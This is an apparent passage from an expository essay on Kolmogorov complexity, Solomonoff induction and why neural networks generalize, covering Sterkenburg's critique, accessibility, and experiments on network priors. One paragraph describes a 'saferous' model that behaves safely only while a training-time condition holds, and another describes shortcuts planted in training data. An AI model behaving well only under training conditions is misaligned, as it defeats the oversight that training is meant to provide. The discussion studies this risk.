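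The theorem offers limited reassurance because, as Sterkenburg explains, it matters whether we choose the machines or the sequence first. If we fix two machines and then consider longer and longer sequences, the difference between the complexities they assign becomes negligible relative to the length. But if we fix the sequence first, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like. The second case applies when we ask whether a particular learned function is simple, because the function is already fixed.

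One could try to rule out machines like C by requiring the machine to be natural. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring the machine to have a short interpreter on some reference machine, but notes that one would then have to choose the reference machine instead.

Enough data eventually outweigh a bad choice of machine in prediction, but they may not do so for an agent whose actions determine which data it receives. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior over environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that gives a high probability to an environment in which any departure from some arbitrary policy leads to zero reward forever. If that probability is 10/11, a departure has an expected reward of at most 1/11. As long as the policy's expected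 reward is above 0.1, AIXI follows it and never collects the evidence that would rule out this environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding a good exploration component can reduce this problem.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal method for inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg restates it as a conflict between two conditions on a universal predictor, that it should eventually learn every computable pattern and that it should itself be computable. No predictor can satisfy both, because for any computable predictor, a program can always output the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability.

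A predictor that learns frequencies might give the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(t + 2) of being a one after seeing k ones in t bits. We can construct a sequence that it predicts badly by always choosing the bit to which it gives the lower probability, with ties going to 0. The probability of a one starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 0. The probability then falls to 1/3, so the next bit is 1, which brings it back to 1/2. The resulting sequence is 010101..., but the predictor's probabilities stay close to 1/2. Its logarithmic loss, the score used earlier to compare predictors, is at least 1,000 after 1,000 bits, while a program that always predicts this alternation has zero loss. We could combine the two predictors, but the combination would also be computable, so there would be another sequence that it never learns.

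Solomonoff's method avoids the argument by giving up computability, and the standard version is designed to give up as little of it as possible. It mixes all probability assignments that a program can approximate from below, and the mixture can itself be approximated from below. But a prediction is the ratio of two of these probabilities, and the ratio of two rising estimates can go up or down. Sterkenburg shows that the predictions cannot be approximated from below. If they could, a program could output 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 passed one half, then output a 0 and start again. Solomonoff's predictor would never learn the resulting sequence, which is impossible because the sequence is computable and the predictor learns every computable sequence.

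The predictions are computable only in the limit, which means a program's estimates eventually converge, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. Anyone who uses such a predictor has to decide when to stop updating the estimate. If they use a computable rule to decide, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

### Sterkenburg's critique of Occam's razor

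Supporters of Solomonoff induction often present it as a foundation for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, because it gives more weight to sequences with short programs and learns every computable pattern. Sterkenburg questions whether the preference for short programs contributes to this success. The proof that the method learns every computable pattern requires only that the method, a weighted mixture of predictors, gives each predictor some positive weight. The preference also depends partly on how the method is described. Feeding the machines tosses of a biased coin instead of a fair one gives exactly the same set of universal priors, but a program's probability then no longer depends on its length alone.

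A defender can correctly answer that some preference among predictors is unavoidable, since infinitely many weights that add up to at most 1 must eventually become small. But we are still free to decide which predictors come early in the list.

Sterkenburg objects to describing Solomonoff induction as a gold standard that practical learning methods approximate, because any computable predictor approximates it, given a suitable choice of machine and of limits on computation. The description therefore fits bad learners as well as good ones. The advice to approximate Solomonoff induction also doesn't specify which of the infinitely many universal predictors to approximate, and any computable approximation lacks the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive.

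Sterkenburg applies this to neural networks. Mingard and colleagues found that the prior of certain networks favours functions that a standard compression algorithm can shorten. Sterkenburg considers this interesting but sees no benefit in calling the prior an approximation to a universal simplicity prior. The finding identifies one particular inductive bias, and researchers still have to work out which kinds of data it suits. The bias may still be useful, but his arguments show that its usefulness depends on the data and cannot be derived from the theory of universal prediction.

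### Accessibility instead of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that "simplicity" can stand for almost any preference, and propose to replace the notion with accessibility. An object is accessible if a short string is enough to locate or produce it, given the information one already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is long. A compressed file is shorter but works only for a reader with the right software. The three words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for a reader who knows where to find a copy. Their term for everything an observer already has is the "information vantage point".

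Formally, the vantage point is a universal machine that can also read a string q of background data. For a programmer, q might be a snapshot of the web, including an interpreter for every programming language in use. Solomonoff induction then works as before, except that the random programs can read q.

The main theorem compares this predictor with any rival. If p is the rival's code and x is the data, then

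loss of the Solomonoff predictor - loss of the rival ≤ I<sub>q</sub>(p : x) + a constant,

where I<sub>q</sub>(p : x) is the rival's information about the data, defined as the number of bits by which access to p shortens the description of x for someone who already has q. A rival whose code contains 1,000 bits of the test answers can win by about 1,000 bits. A rival whose code contains a million random digits gains nothing from them if they are unrelated to the data. The older bound depends on the length of the rival's whole code, so in this case it would allow an advantage of millions of bits.

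By a companion theorem, a program of r bits, working from q and a source of random bits, will on average produce a rival predictor with at most about r bits of information about the data. So nobody can expect to write a much better predictor starting from q unless they already know something about the answers that is not in q.

In the modulo-19 example, a short program can select f<sub>1</sub> after the first observation. To select f<sub>2</sub> before seeing all three, a program would have to contain information equivalent to the missing observations. This is why the class containing f<sub>2</sub> seems tailored to the observations. It would not seem so to an observer whose background data prominently featured x<sup>3</sup> - 4x<sup>2</sup>.

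### Does accessibility answer the critics?

The proposal gives a reason to choose one machine over others, namely that it contains everything you know, but you still have to choose. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that one could build the background data into the machine, which turns their method back into ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different machine. They also need a common reference machine to keep the constant small, and suggest one that people could agree on, perhaps one that is easy to build physically.

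Accessibility is close to Goodman's entrenchment, but it has a unit of measurement. "Green" is more accessible than "grue" because our books, databases and programs are full of it. A community with records in the grue language would find "grue" more accessible, and the theorem would apply to it equally well, so the theorem does not settle who is right about the emeralds. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that we cannot be sure their predictor will be accurate, only that no realistic alternative will be much better.

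Putnam's argument is still a problem because the predictor in the theorem is uncomputable, so nobody can run it. The theorem compares this predictor with methods that people can run, and gives no guarantee about how two practical learners compare with each other. Ebtekar and colleagues treat their predictor as an ideal for unlimited computation and set aside the trade-off between time and data.

The bound also depends on how we score predictions. It holds for the logarithmic loss, which lets an uncertain predictor hedge. If we only count mistakes, an adversary can construct a sequence on which the Solomonoff predictor gets every bit wrong. On that sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" gets at least half of the bits right, though both predictors contain almost no information about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that such a sequence is unlikely to occur naturally, since no program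 can generate it, and they speculate that a modified bound would cover this case.

They also apply grue to AI safety. A response is "saferous" if it is safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E holds throughout training, training on safe responses is also training on saferous ones. Accessibility favours "safe" over "saferous" only by about the number of bits needed to specify E, which may be very small if the model can easily detect E.

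Accessibility is a better account than absolute simplicity of what an observer should believe, because it makes the dependence on background knowledge explicit. But using it to explain why networks generalize requires a description of the network's vantage point that does not come from observing which functions the network is biased toward. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest describing an untrained network's vantage point by common computing primitives, but they leave open whether the network's bias extends to short programs in general.

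### Changing what a learner can read

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* studies how the choice of description language affects generalization in practice. It treats any assignment of code lengths that satisfies the Kraft inequality as a description language, and considers a learner that picks the shortest rule that fits its training data. If the true rule takes L bits, then after n random examples the learner's error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

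(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

with probability at least 1 - δ. For a rule of 100 bits, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 7.2%. In a language where the same rule takes 200 bits, the limit is 14.2%, and roughly twice as many examples bring it back down. As long as the new examples come from the same source, a language that makes rules longer by a constant factor weakens the guarantee by about that factor.

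However, the learner may choose a different rule in each language, and these rules can disagree on inputs unlike the training examples. Suppose the correct rule accepts strings of zeros followed by equally many ones, and the training data are all strings of up to four bits. Of these, the correct rule accepts only 01 and 0011. A rule that lists these two strings also fits the data and may be shorter than a rule that counts, but it rejects every longer string that the correct rule accepts.

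The experiments compare two ways of training a small language model to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 10. A chain-of-thought model reads the whole record of the calculation so far. A recursive model reads only the subproblem it is working on, and passes the answer back when it has finished. In terms of description length, the restriction gives an infinite length to every rule that depends on text outside the current subproblem. The chain-of-thought model can imitate the recursive one with a constant-factor increase in size, so the theory predicts similar results on familiar data. On records no longer than those in training, which had a limit of 595 tokens (units of text), the two were almost equally accurate. On longer records they were not:

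| Length of record, relative to the training limit | Chain of thought | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

To find out what the chain-of-thought model had learned, the researchers planted shortcuts in the training data. In one test, a number earlier in the record always equalled the final answer. After training, the model was 100% accurate on similar data. When the number no longer matched the answer, the model's accuracy fell to 7.0%, and it gave the planted number 92.7% of the time. The recursive model scored 87.3%, because the number was outside its subproblem and it did not have access to it. Across six such tests, the chain-of-thought model scored between 0.3% and 14.7% once the shortcut stopped working, while the recursive model scored between 86.0% and 99.7%.

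These results are strong evidence that what a learner can read affects which rule it learns. The link to description length is less direct, because the researchers trained the models in the usual way and did not measure the length of the learned rules. The restriction worked because its designers knew that each answer depends only on its own subproblem. In a task where the answer depended on the surrounding text, the same restriction would make the correct rule impossible to express.

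## Why is Kolmogorov complexity hard to apply to a trained network?

Kolmogorov complexity applies to a string, or to a function with exact inputs and outputs. We can get such an object from a trained network in several ways, and the resulting objects can have very different complexities. So even after choosing a universal machine, we have to decide which object to measure.

### Which object?

For the image network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, there are at least three candidates. The table gives the length of a plain description of each, before any compression:

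| Object | Contents of a plain description | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file | 1,649,402 weights of 32 bits | 53 million |
| Function on the training images | 50,000 class labels | 166,000 |
| Function on all possible images | one class label for each of 2<sup>24,576</sup> images | more than 2<sup>24,576</sup> |

The weight file contains details that don't affect the outputs, such as the order of the neurons. In the seven-bit network, specifying that order takes about 318 bits.

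The complexity of a network's outputs on the training images cannot distinguish between networks that fit the data. This network labels every training image correctly, so its outputs on those images are just the training labels. Any other network that fits the data produces the same string of labels, even if it does no better than chance on new images. The complexity of that string is therefore a property of the data.

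A program computes f only if it gives the network's answer on all 2<sup>24,576</sup> possible images. Nearly all of them look like static, and how the network classifies static doesn't matter when we ask whether it generalizes. Yet a short program that agreed with the network on every photograph would not compute f if it differed on some of the static. We could restrict the domain to photographs, but then we would need an exact definition of a photograph.

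### Precision and tolerance

The complexity also depends on what we count as the network's output. A classifier usually computes numerical scores and then converts them into a class. Suppose a network with seven-bit inputs gives a negative score on all 128 of them, and a negative score means class 0. If we count the class as the output, the network computes a constant function, which has a very short program. If we count the scores instead, the outputs are 128 numbers of 32 bits each, or 4,096 bits in total, and there may be no exact description much shorter than the full list.

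The last digits can even depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 - 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, but 100,000,000 + (-100,000,000 + 1) equals 0, because the format cannot represent -99,999,999 and rounds it to -100,000,000. A different chip may add the same numbers in a different order. Strictly speaking, the same weights then compute a different function, which may have a different complexity.

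Kolmogorov complexity is even harder to apply when the weights are treated as real numbers. A real number has infinitely many binary digits, so a single weight could store any amount of data, including the whole table of a random function. There are only countably many programs, so almost all real numbers have no program that generates their digits. The function f(x) = wx therefore has infinite complexity for almost every real w. Shaw and colleagues give a definition for real-valued functions in which the program receives a requested precision along with the input and only has to answer to within that precision. This gives f finite complexity for a weight such as π, but a program for a typical w would still need infinitely many digits. They build their own theory on rational outputs, since networks in practice have finite precision.

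Other measures of the information in weights have the same problem. Yang, Shi and colleagues point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) that the information the weights contain about the training data can be infinite when training is deterministic. They add that any code for the weights requires a choice of precision, which affects the trade-off between a short description of the model and a good fit.

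An obvious solution is to ignore small differences. For a given tolerance, we can define the complexity of f as the lowest K(g) of any function g that differs from f by no more than the tolerance. For functions of seven bits, the tolerance can be a number of errors:

- With no errors allowed, a random function has a complexity of at least 118 bits with a probability of more than 99.9%.
- With 12 errors allowed, each program is close enough to about 2.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> tables, and the same counting argument guarantees only 63 bits.
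- With 64 errors allowed, every function is about as simple as a constant one, because either "always 0" or "always 1" is right on at least half of the inputs.

In the last case, parity, the constant function and the random function all have about the same complexity, so a tolerance is useful only if it is small enough to preserve the differences that matter.

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) estimated the complexity of small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained on arithmetic modulo 113. They rounded each network's weights, replaced its weight matrices with simpler approximations and compressed the result with ordinary software. They kept the smallest file whose loss (a measure of error) on the training data stayed within a set tolerance. These files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods.

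The compressed size of the unmodified weights hardly changed during training, because it mostly reflected noise from the random starting weights and the training procedure. With the tolerance, the estimated complexity rose while the networks memorized their examples and fell as they learned the general rule. Networks trained without a complexity penalty never generalized, and their estimated complexity mostly stayed high. A tolerance can therefore reveal differences that noise would hide, but this one applies only to the training data, so the simplified network might behave differently from the original on new inputs. DeMoss and colleagues also note that no general method can remove the noise, because it is undecidable whether a piece of information is random.

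*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) observes that equivalence within a tolerance need not be transitive. With a tolerance of 0.1, an output of 0 matches 0.08, and 0.08 matches 0.16, but 0 does not match 0.16. We therefore can't sort functions into groups of equivalent functions and assign each group one complexity.

### Short recipes for long files

A billion random 16-bit weights fill 2 GB, and compression software can barely shrink the file. But computers normally produce random weights from a short seed, using a pseudorandom generator. The generator in JAX, a machine-learning library, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*). The code and the seed fit in a few kilobytes, so the 16-billion-bit file's Kolmogorov complexity is at most some tens of thousands of bits. An untrained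 network is therefore simple by this measure, however irregular its function looks.

The same reasoning applies to trained networks. If training is deterministic, a program can rebuild the final weights by repeating the run with the same code, data and seed. Yang and colleagues describe a sender and a receiver who share the training code, the starting weights and the training inputs. Once the receiver has the labels, they can reproduce the trained network without being sent its final weights. If the run is not deterministic, for example because the chip adds numbers in an unpredictable order, the program must also include a record of the effects of this randomness.

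Such a recipe can be far shorter than any direct compression of the weights. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network with billions of weights trained on only a few data points. The network must be highly compressible, but its weights typically don't include many zeros or form low-rank matrices, the two regularities that standard compression methods rely on.

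The recipe may also leave out what we would normally say the network learned. AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its weights take up megabytes, but the rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both short. Finzi and colleagues argue that Kolmogorov complexity therefore implies AlphaZero learned almost nothing, and so fails to count what it gained from thousands of hours of computation.

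For networks trained on generated data, the length of the training script also limits how much their complexities can differ. The data in DeMoss and colleagues' experiments follow a one-line rule, such as multiplying two numbers modulo 113. A script can generate the data, select the training examples with a seed, and train the network. If the script takes 4 kilobytes, no network it produces has a complexity above about 33,000 bits, even though the main weight matrices of the one-layer version take up 6.3 million bits. The scripts for a network that generalizes and one that only memorizes differ in a few settings, so this upper bound is nearly the same for both.

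On CIFAR-10, the bound can even rank two networks in the wrong order. Both of Zhang and colleagues' runs use the same images, so we can treat the images as given. The recipe for the network trained on true labels must include those labels, which take up to 166,000 bits. If a pseudorandom generator produced the random labels, the recipe for the other network needs only another seed and a few lines of code. The network that scores 9.78% on new images then has a much lower upper bound than the one that scores 85.75%. A shorter description of the true labels would narrow the gap, but it would reverse the order only if it were about as short as the extra seed and code.

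If the random labels came from coin tosses or dice rolls instead, the learned function would almost certainly have a complexity of about 166,000 bits or more, because running its program on the images returns the labels. So its complexity depends heavily on the source of the labels. Yet no known practical test can distinguish the output of a good generator from true randomness, and we would expect training to go the same way in both cases.

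Limiting the running time solves only part of this problem. Levin's Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so repeating a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> steps adds about 80 bits. A stricter rule could allow only as much time as the network needs to process one input, which would exclude programs that first repeat the training. But Finzi and colleagues note that pseudorandom generators are fast, so their random-looking output has low complexity even with a time limit.

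### When the constant matters

A training script doesn't give a useful upper bound on the complexity of a function of seven bits, because a 4-kilobyte script is 256 times as long as the function's 128-bit truth table. The table gives a better bound, but 128 bits may be less than the constant in the invariance theorem.

Shaw and colleagues warn that the constant becomes negligible only as the complexity of the data grows, and that real datasets are finite. A 100,000-bit interpreter between two languages would be 0.2% of the length of the image network's weight file, but 60% of the length of its training labels. The more we compress a network, the larger the constant becomes relative to the compressed length.

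### Programs that a network cannot run

A standard feedforward network performs a fixed number of steps, while a program can repeat an instruction as often as necessary. Such a network is therefore not a universal machine, so the argument behind the invariance theorem works in only one direction. Any network can be turned into a program, but a short program may have no small network that computes the same function.

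Shaw and colleagues show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, using a number of layers proportional to the number of steps the machine takes. A program that runs for a million steps therefore needs on the order of a million layers in their construction. The network's description can stay short if all layers share the same weights, as in looped networks, but most networks have separate weights in each layer.

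As an extreme example, the function that adds BusyBeaver(9) to its input has low Kolmogorov complexity, but a network that computes it would need more output neurons than there are atoms in the observable universe. BusyBeaver(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. BusyBeaver(5) is 47,176,870, and BusyBeaver(6) already has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A program can compute BusyBeaver(9) by running the record-holding nine-state machine and counting its steps. Specifying that machine takes only 96 bits, although nobody knows which machine it is.

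A function can have a short program but no network of reasonable size even when its output is a single bit. A fixed architecture with 10 million weights of 32 bits has 2<sup>320,000,000</sup> possible weight settings, so it can compute at most that many functions. There are 2<sup>1,073,741,824</sup> functions that take 30 bits and return one bit. A short program can go through their truth tables in order, check each against every weight setting, and stop at the first table that no setting produces. The search would take absurdly long, but it is finite, so the function it finds has low Kolmogorov complexity even though the network can't compute it with any weights.

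Nobody would train a network on either of these functions. A more ordinary example is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. A program can do this with a single instruction, whatever the length of the input. To compute the same function, a fully connected network needs a separate connection from each input bit to the matching output bit, and it must learn each one from examples.

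Suppose we train such a network to copy its input, using only odd numbers written in binary. The last bit of every training example is 1, so a network that always outputs 1 there fits the data perfectly. Given 6 (110), it may return 7 (111). Training only on small numbers causes the same problem with the leading bits, which are always 0. A network that applies the same weights to every position would avoid this, because what it learned about copying one bit would apply to all of them. So how simple the identity function is for a network depends on the architecture, even though the function's Kolmogorov complexity is the same for every architecture.

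### Short programs that training does not find

A function has low Kolmogorov complexity if a short program for it exists, even if no one can find that program. But gradient descent starts from particular weights and repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the error, so each step depends on the current weights and not only on the function they compute.

A ReLU neuron can compute the same function with different weights but change by different amounts in training. Let w be its incoming weight and v its outgoing weight, so that it multiplies positive inputs by wv. The product is 1 both when w = v = 1 and when w = 10 and v = 0.1, so the function is the same. But a small gradient step changes the product by an amount roughly proportional to w<sup>2</sup> + v<sup>2</sup>, which is 2 for the equal weights and 100.01 for the unequal ones. The same training example therefore changes the function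 about 50 times as much when the weights are unequal. K cannot predict this difference because it is the same for both sets of weights.

Shaw and colleagues tested whether training finds a simple solution when one is available. They used a compiler to construct a transformer that computes parity, and compared it with transformers of the same kind trained from random weights. The training objective was the number of bits needed to describe the weights, under a flexible code that also adapts during training, plus the number of bits needed to correct the network's predictions:

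| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit only | not applicable | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Fit and description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Constructed | Fit and description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The constructed solution was over 3,000 times shorter and worked on longer inputs, but standard training methods did not find it from random weights, even though the objective rewarded short descriptions. Training a small network on an identity task had the same result. The researchers suspect the code was part of the problem, because it settled early on a single cluster for all the weights instead of several. The result shows that an architecture can contain a simple solution that training does not find, though a better training method might find it.

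Good weights may also be hard to find even when they exist. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow prove in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) that finding weights with an error below a given threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most experts expect this problem to be harder than anything in NP. The theorem is about the worst case, and large networks often fit their training data easily, as the experiment with random labels showed. But it implies that there is probably no efficient method that always finds good weights when they exist, even if they don't have to be the simplest ones.

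### Checking that two networks agree

To show that a learned function has low complexity, we need a short program and a way to check that it computes the same function. If the short program is a smaller network, we have to check whether the two networks are equivalent.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows that a computer can decide in polynomial time whether two ReLU networks with one hidden layer compute the same function. With any fixed number of hidden layers above one, the problem is coNP-complete. A computer can then quickly check evidence that two networks differ, but there is probably no fast general method for establishing that they agree.

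The proof starts by subtracting one network from the other, which gives a single network that outputs zero everywhere exactly when the two compute the same function. It then converts a logical formula with n true-or-false variables into a network with n inputs and two hidden layers, whose output is positive near each assignment that makes the formula true and zero everywhere else. A fast test for whether a network always outputs zero would therefore also determine whether any assignment makes the formula true, which is a standard NP-complete problem. Under a common conjecture in complexity theory, the time such a test needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

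Even a constant function is hard to recognize from a network's weights. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network computes the constant 0 function is NP-hard. With seven input bits, we can run the network on all 128 inputs, but each additional bit doubles the number of runs.

Checking whether two networks are equivalent remains hard even if their outputs may differ within a tolerance. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a proof that this problem is coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) identifies a flaw in an earlier argument that finding a violation of the tolerance is in NP, but the flaw does not affect the argument for hardness. Classifiers can instead be counted as equivalent if they always choose the same class, and the 2024 paper proves that finding an input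 on which they choose differently is NP-complete.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks might be easier to compare than networks built to encode logical formulas. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that the difficulty probably remains for generic weights, meaning weights without special coincidences, because every hard case has generic weights arbitrarily close to it. This supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it, since a small change to the weights could turn a hard case into an easy one.

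### If K were computable

Suppose a device could give the exact Kolmogorov complexity of any function we specified. The difficulty of checking equivalence would then matter least, because we would not have to find and verify a short program ourselves. The additive constant would remain, but we could make results comparable by agreeing on a machine, and the choice of machine would matter little for large differences in complexity.

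Choosing an object and a tolerance would be a more serious problem, since different choices could rank the same two networks differently. Still, researchers could state their choices and test how much the results depend on them. The short recipes would cause more trouble than they do now, because an exact value of K would reflect every recipe, even those nobody has noticed. A strict time limit would exclude recipes that repeat the training run, but would still allow those that generate pseudorandom weights and labels.

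The most serious obstacles are that networks cannot run every short program efficiently and that training does not find every simple solution a network can express. Computing K exactly would not remove either obstacle, because K does not depend on the architecture or the training method. To predict what a network will learn, a measure must account for at least the architecture.

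## Are functions that fill more of weight space simpler?

One measure of complexity that depends on the architecture starts from the network's prior over functions, P(f). We draw the weights at random many times, record which function the network computes each time, and use the frequencies to estimate P(f). The complexity of f is then -log<sub>2</sub> P(f), so a function that comes up once in 1,000 draws has a complexity of about 10 bits. P(f) is also the share of weight space that f fills, if we weight each region by how often the draws land in it, so researchers often call it the function's volume. Every network favours simple functions by this definition, so we need an independent measure of simplicity to test whether functions with large volumes are simple.

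### An upper bound on volume

Valle Pérez and colleagues rely on a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived in 2018. It carries half of the coding theorem over from universal machines to any map with a short description, including the parameter-function map:

1. Suppose the computer stores all the weights in n bits, so that there are finitely many settings. A program that contains n and a description of the architecture can run through every setting and count how many produce each function.
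2. The counts give P(f) for every function, and therefore a prefix code in which f has a codeword of about -log<sub>2</sub> P(f) bits.
3. The program followed by this codeword is a description of f. If the program takes c bits, then K(f) ≤ -log<sub>2</sub> P(f) + c.
4. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2<sup>-K(f)+c</sup>.

In practice, researchers replace K with a computable estimate in different units, so they write the bound as P(f) ≤ 2<sup>-aK(f)+b</sup>. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f.

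The bound prevents a complex function from being common, but a simple function may still be rare. On a universal machine, the shortest program for x guarantees it a probability of at least 2<sup>-K(x)</sup>, but a network may have no weight setting that plays the role of that program. For example, a perceptron, which is a network with a single neuron, cannot compute parity with any weights, so parity has zero probability there despite its short program. Dingle and colleagues also showed that a random draw usually gives an output whose probability is close to the bound, but this result only describes outputs that random draws produce.

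Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, point out that the bound does not establish any bias, because it would also hold if all 2<sup>128</sup> functions of seven bits were equally likely. The proof also applies only to the true K, and only when K(f) is large. For seven-bit functions K(f) is almost certainly too small, because the program in step 1 takes more bits than a 128-bit truth table, and the bound then permits probabilities above 1. Whether the formula fits small networks therefore has to be tested by experiment.

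For a perceptron with no threshold, the same researchers proved directly that a bias exists. If the weight distribution stays the same when any weight changes sign, the number of inputs on which a seven-input perceptron returns 1 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 127. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and shows that each of the 128 ways to choose their signs gives a different count. Only the constant function returns 1 on no inputs, so it has a probability of 1/128. Seven functions return 1 on exactly one input, so their average probability is 1/896. Far more functions share each count near 64, so their average probability is much lower. Random perceptrons therefore favour individual functions whose truth tables are mostly 0s or mostly 1s, and in very wide networks the effect grows with each added ReLU layer. But the truth tables of parity and of a random function both contain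 about 64 ones, so this theorem doesn't distinguish between them.

### Lempel-Ziv complexity

Most of the experiments estimate K with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a method of file compression. It cuts a string into words from left to right. Each word is the shortest stretch that has not occurred earlier in the string, and the last word may be incomplete. The truth table of parity on three bits, 01101001, gives five words:

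- 0 is new, and so is 1.
- The next symbol is another 1, which has occurred before, but 10 has not, so the third word is 10.
- Next come 1 and 10, which have both occurred, but 100 has not, so the fourth word is 100.
- The remaining 1 is the fifth word.

The version that Valle Pérez and colleagues use counts the words in the string and in its reverse, takes the average, and multiplies it by log<sub>2</sub> of the string's length. A string of all zeros or all ones instead scores log<sub>2</sub> of its length. The table above also has five words in reverse, so it scores 3 × 5 = 15. This is more than the table's 8 bits, so the score is not an actual code length, though it is useful for comparisons.

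With seven input bits, the constant function scores 7. The parity table has 13 words in both directions, so it scores 91. The first 128 binary digits of π after the point, an example of an irregular table, have 21 words forwards and 22 backwards, so they score 150.5. Coin tosses typically score about the same. Lempel-Ziv complexity therefore doesn't detect that a short program can generate the digits of π, so Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that the map does not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs like these.

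The score also depends on the order in which we list the inputs, although the order is not part of the function. In a Gray code, each input differs from the previous one in a single bit, so the parity table becomes 010101..., which has only three words:

| Order of the inputs | Constant | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Counting order | 7 | 91 |
| By number of 1s | 7 | 49 |
| Gray code | 7 | 21 |

A table filled in by coin tosses scores about 150 in any order chosen before the tosses. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider the effect of the order negligible as long as the order is easy to describe. This is correct for Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can rearrange the table. It isn't guaranteed for Lempel-Ziv complexity, and switching between two simple orders changes the score of parity by a factor of more than four.

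### Random networks on seven bits

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to 10<sup>10</sup> random weight settings for their network with two hidden layers. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), so the most common one came up in roughly 1% of draws. If the same law holds for all 2<sup>128</sup> functions, a typical random function takes between 133 and 134 bits to encode, slightly more than its truth table. All the common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The result hardly changed when the researchers drew the weights from other distributions.

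The constant function is therefore simple by volume, and a random function is complex. Parity is probably complex by volume too, even though its Kolmogorov complexity is low. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues cite a result that very wide random networks are biased towards functions that are robust to changes in the input, and no function is less robust than parity.

Studying a single prior can't show that this bias is what makes trained networks generalize, so Mingard and colleagues varied the bias. They used networks with ten layers of 40 neurons and the tanh activation, an S-shaped curve that keeps each neuron's output between -1 and 1. In these networks, differences between two inputs shrink from layer to layer when the random starting weights are small (the ordered regime), and small differences grow when the weights are large (the chaotic regime). Using 10<sup>8</sup> random draws at each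 setting, they found that increasing the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1 to 8 weakened the bias towards functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The same change has almost no effect in ReLU networks.

The weaker bias led to the extra errors on simple targets in the task with 64 training inputs and also changed which functions the networks learned. Over 1,000 random starts for each target, the most common learned function was typically simpler than the target at a standard deviation of 1, while the learned functions were typically more complex at a standard deviation of 8.

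In another test, with 100 training inputs, the researchers discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity. Raising this limit above the target function's complexity steadily increased the errors of a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the training data. It had little effect on the errors of the strongly biased network, which rarely found the complex functions even when they were allowed.

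### How the bias cancels the number of functions

Even at a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average function. This bias was still too weak, because there are so many more complex functions than simple ones.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2<sup>K</sup>. If each such function f has a probability P(f) of about 2<sup>-K</sup>, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the bias toward simplicity is weaker, with P(f) about 2<sup>-K/2</sup>, the total at level K grows like 2<sup>K/2</sup>. Functions of complexity 100 are then together about a trillion (2<sup>40</sup>) times as likely as functions of complexity 20, even though each one is far less likely.

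Mingard and colleagues found that when the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the total probability of all functions at a given complexity was nearly the same for every level of complexity. At a standard deviation of 8, the probability was heavily concentrated on complex functions. The rank law in the ReLU network is balanced like the first case. The probabilities between any rank and twice that rank add up to about 1/128, so each of the 128 doublings has an equal share.

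When every level of complexity has about the same total prior probability, the training data can determine how complex the learned function is. A function that is wrong on a quarter of all inputs has a chance of about 0.75<sup>64</sup>, or 1 in 100 million, of fitting 64 random examples. Mingard and colleagues estimated this chance for the most accurate functions at each level of complexity and multiplied it by that level's total prior probability. For several targets and training-set sizes, the product closely predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between P(f) and complexity, because the prediction uses no information from training.

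### Which complexity measure does the prior follow?

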